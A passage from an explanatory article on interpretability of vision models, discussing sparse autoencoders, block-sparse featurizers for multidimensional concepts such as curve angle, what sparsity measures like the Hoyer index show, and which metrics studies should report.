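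Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that description length can only compare autoencoders with nearly equal reconstruction error. At a fixed dictionary size, changing L0 also changes the error, so we can't use description length to choose L0. It is more useful for comparing different designs once we have decided how much error to accept.

### Concepts that need more than one direction

Sparsity scores can also favour decompositions that split a concept into fragments if the concept doesn't lie along a single line. Suppose two channels represent the angle θ of a curve as (cos θ, sin θ), so the possible angles form a circle. If only one mode can be active at a time, eight evenly spaced modes miss up to 15% of the squared activity. Reducing this maximum error to 1% takes 32 modes, each for a narrow range of angles. Two modes used together, with loadings of either sign, describe every angle exactly.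 The 32-mode dictionary has sparser loadings, but it hides that the angles all belong to one concept.

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun address this by grouping modes into blocks. In the simplest version, the encoder computes the loadings for every block, keeps the blocks with the largest L2 norms, and sets the rest to zero. Few blocks are active at once, but the loadings within an active block can all be non-zero.

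On artificial activations made from curved surfaces, the blocks recovered the surfaces much better than a sparse autoencoder did, even when Fel and colleagues chose the autoencoder's best modes for each comparison. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, single neurons and autoencoder modes each responded to part of the range of curve angles, while one block covered the full rotation. The block also contained a direction whose value repeats every 180 degrees as the curve rotates. This could explain earlier researchers' unexplained observation that some curve neurons respond equally to a curve and its upside-down version.

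Fel and colleagues also trained 32,000 blocks of 16 dimensions each on DINOv3, a vision model. Most blocks effectively used two to four dimensions, which the researchers take as a sign that most visual concepts are multidimensional. Some of this may come from the method, because a block that contained two unrelated concepts would also use two dimensions. Fitting blocks to artificial data made only of straight lines would show how often blocks combine unrelated concepts.

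The block method's developers report that it achieves a shorter description length than other methods on vision models. Description length is a fairer comparison than the number of active blocks, because ten active blocks of 16 modes each can have 160 non-zero loadings, while an autoencoder with ten active modes has only ten. The developers acknowledge that blocks are unlikely to suit every network.

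### What sparsity is still good for

Sparsity remains useful for choosing between equally accurate fits. The principal components of the dog and car images fit as well as the dog and car modes, but each has a Hoyer index of only 0.16, while the modes average 0.70. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if examples tend to involve one mode at a time, rotating the modes usually makes the loadings less sparse, so choosing the sparsest fit recovers the original axes. It also warns that the classical guarantees assume a known dictionary, whereas an autoencoder has to learn one. The sparsest fit can still have the wrong axes when concepts nearly always occur together.

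Sparsity also limits how many weights we have to inspect. If ten modes are active on an image and each has 20 strong channels, we have at most 200 weights to look at. With 100 active modes, we could have up to 2,000, almost as many as the 2,048 channels in the last block of ResNet-50. This benefit requires sparse loadings as well as sparse modes, so a high Hoyer index for the modes alone doesn't guarantee it.

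A study that uses sparsity as evidence should therefore report it with the numbers that could explain it or show its cost. Melander and colleagues report some of these for ResNet-50:

| What to report | What it helps us check | Reported for CODEC? |
|---|---|---|
| Hoyer index of the data | Whether the modes are sparse only because the data are | Yes |
| Hoyer index of the modes, with the effective number of channels | How many channels we have to inspect | Median index only |
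| Active modes per input | Whether sparse modes come at the cost of dense loadings | No |
| Dictionary size and number of modes in use | Whether the dictionary is memorising inputs | Yes |
| Reconstruction error at several values of L0 | Whether a method is better or just less sparse | R² at three thresholds, without L0 |
| Change in the output after replacing the activations | Whether the missing activity matters | No |
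| Share of modes that reappear with another seed | Whether single modes are repeatable | Only for class sums |
| Label matches or ablation effects, with their variation between runs | Whether sparsity improves anything we care about | Yes, and both changed little with another seed |
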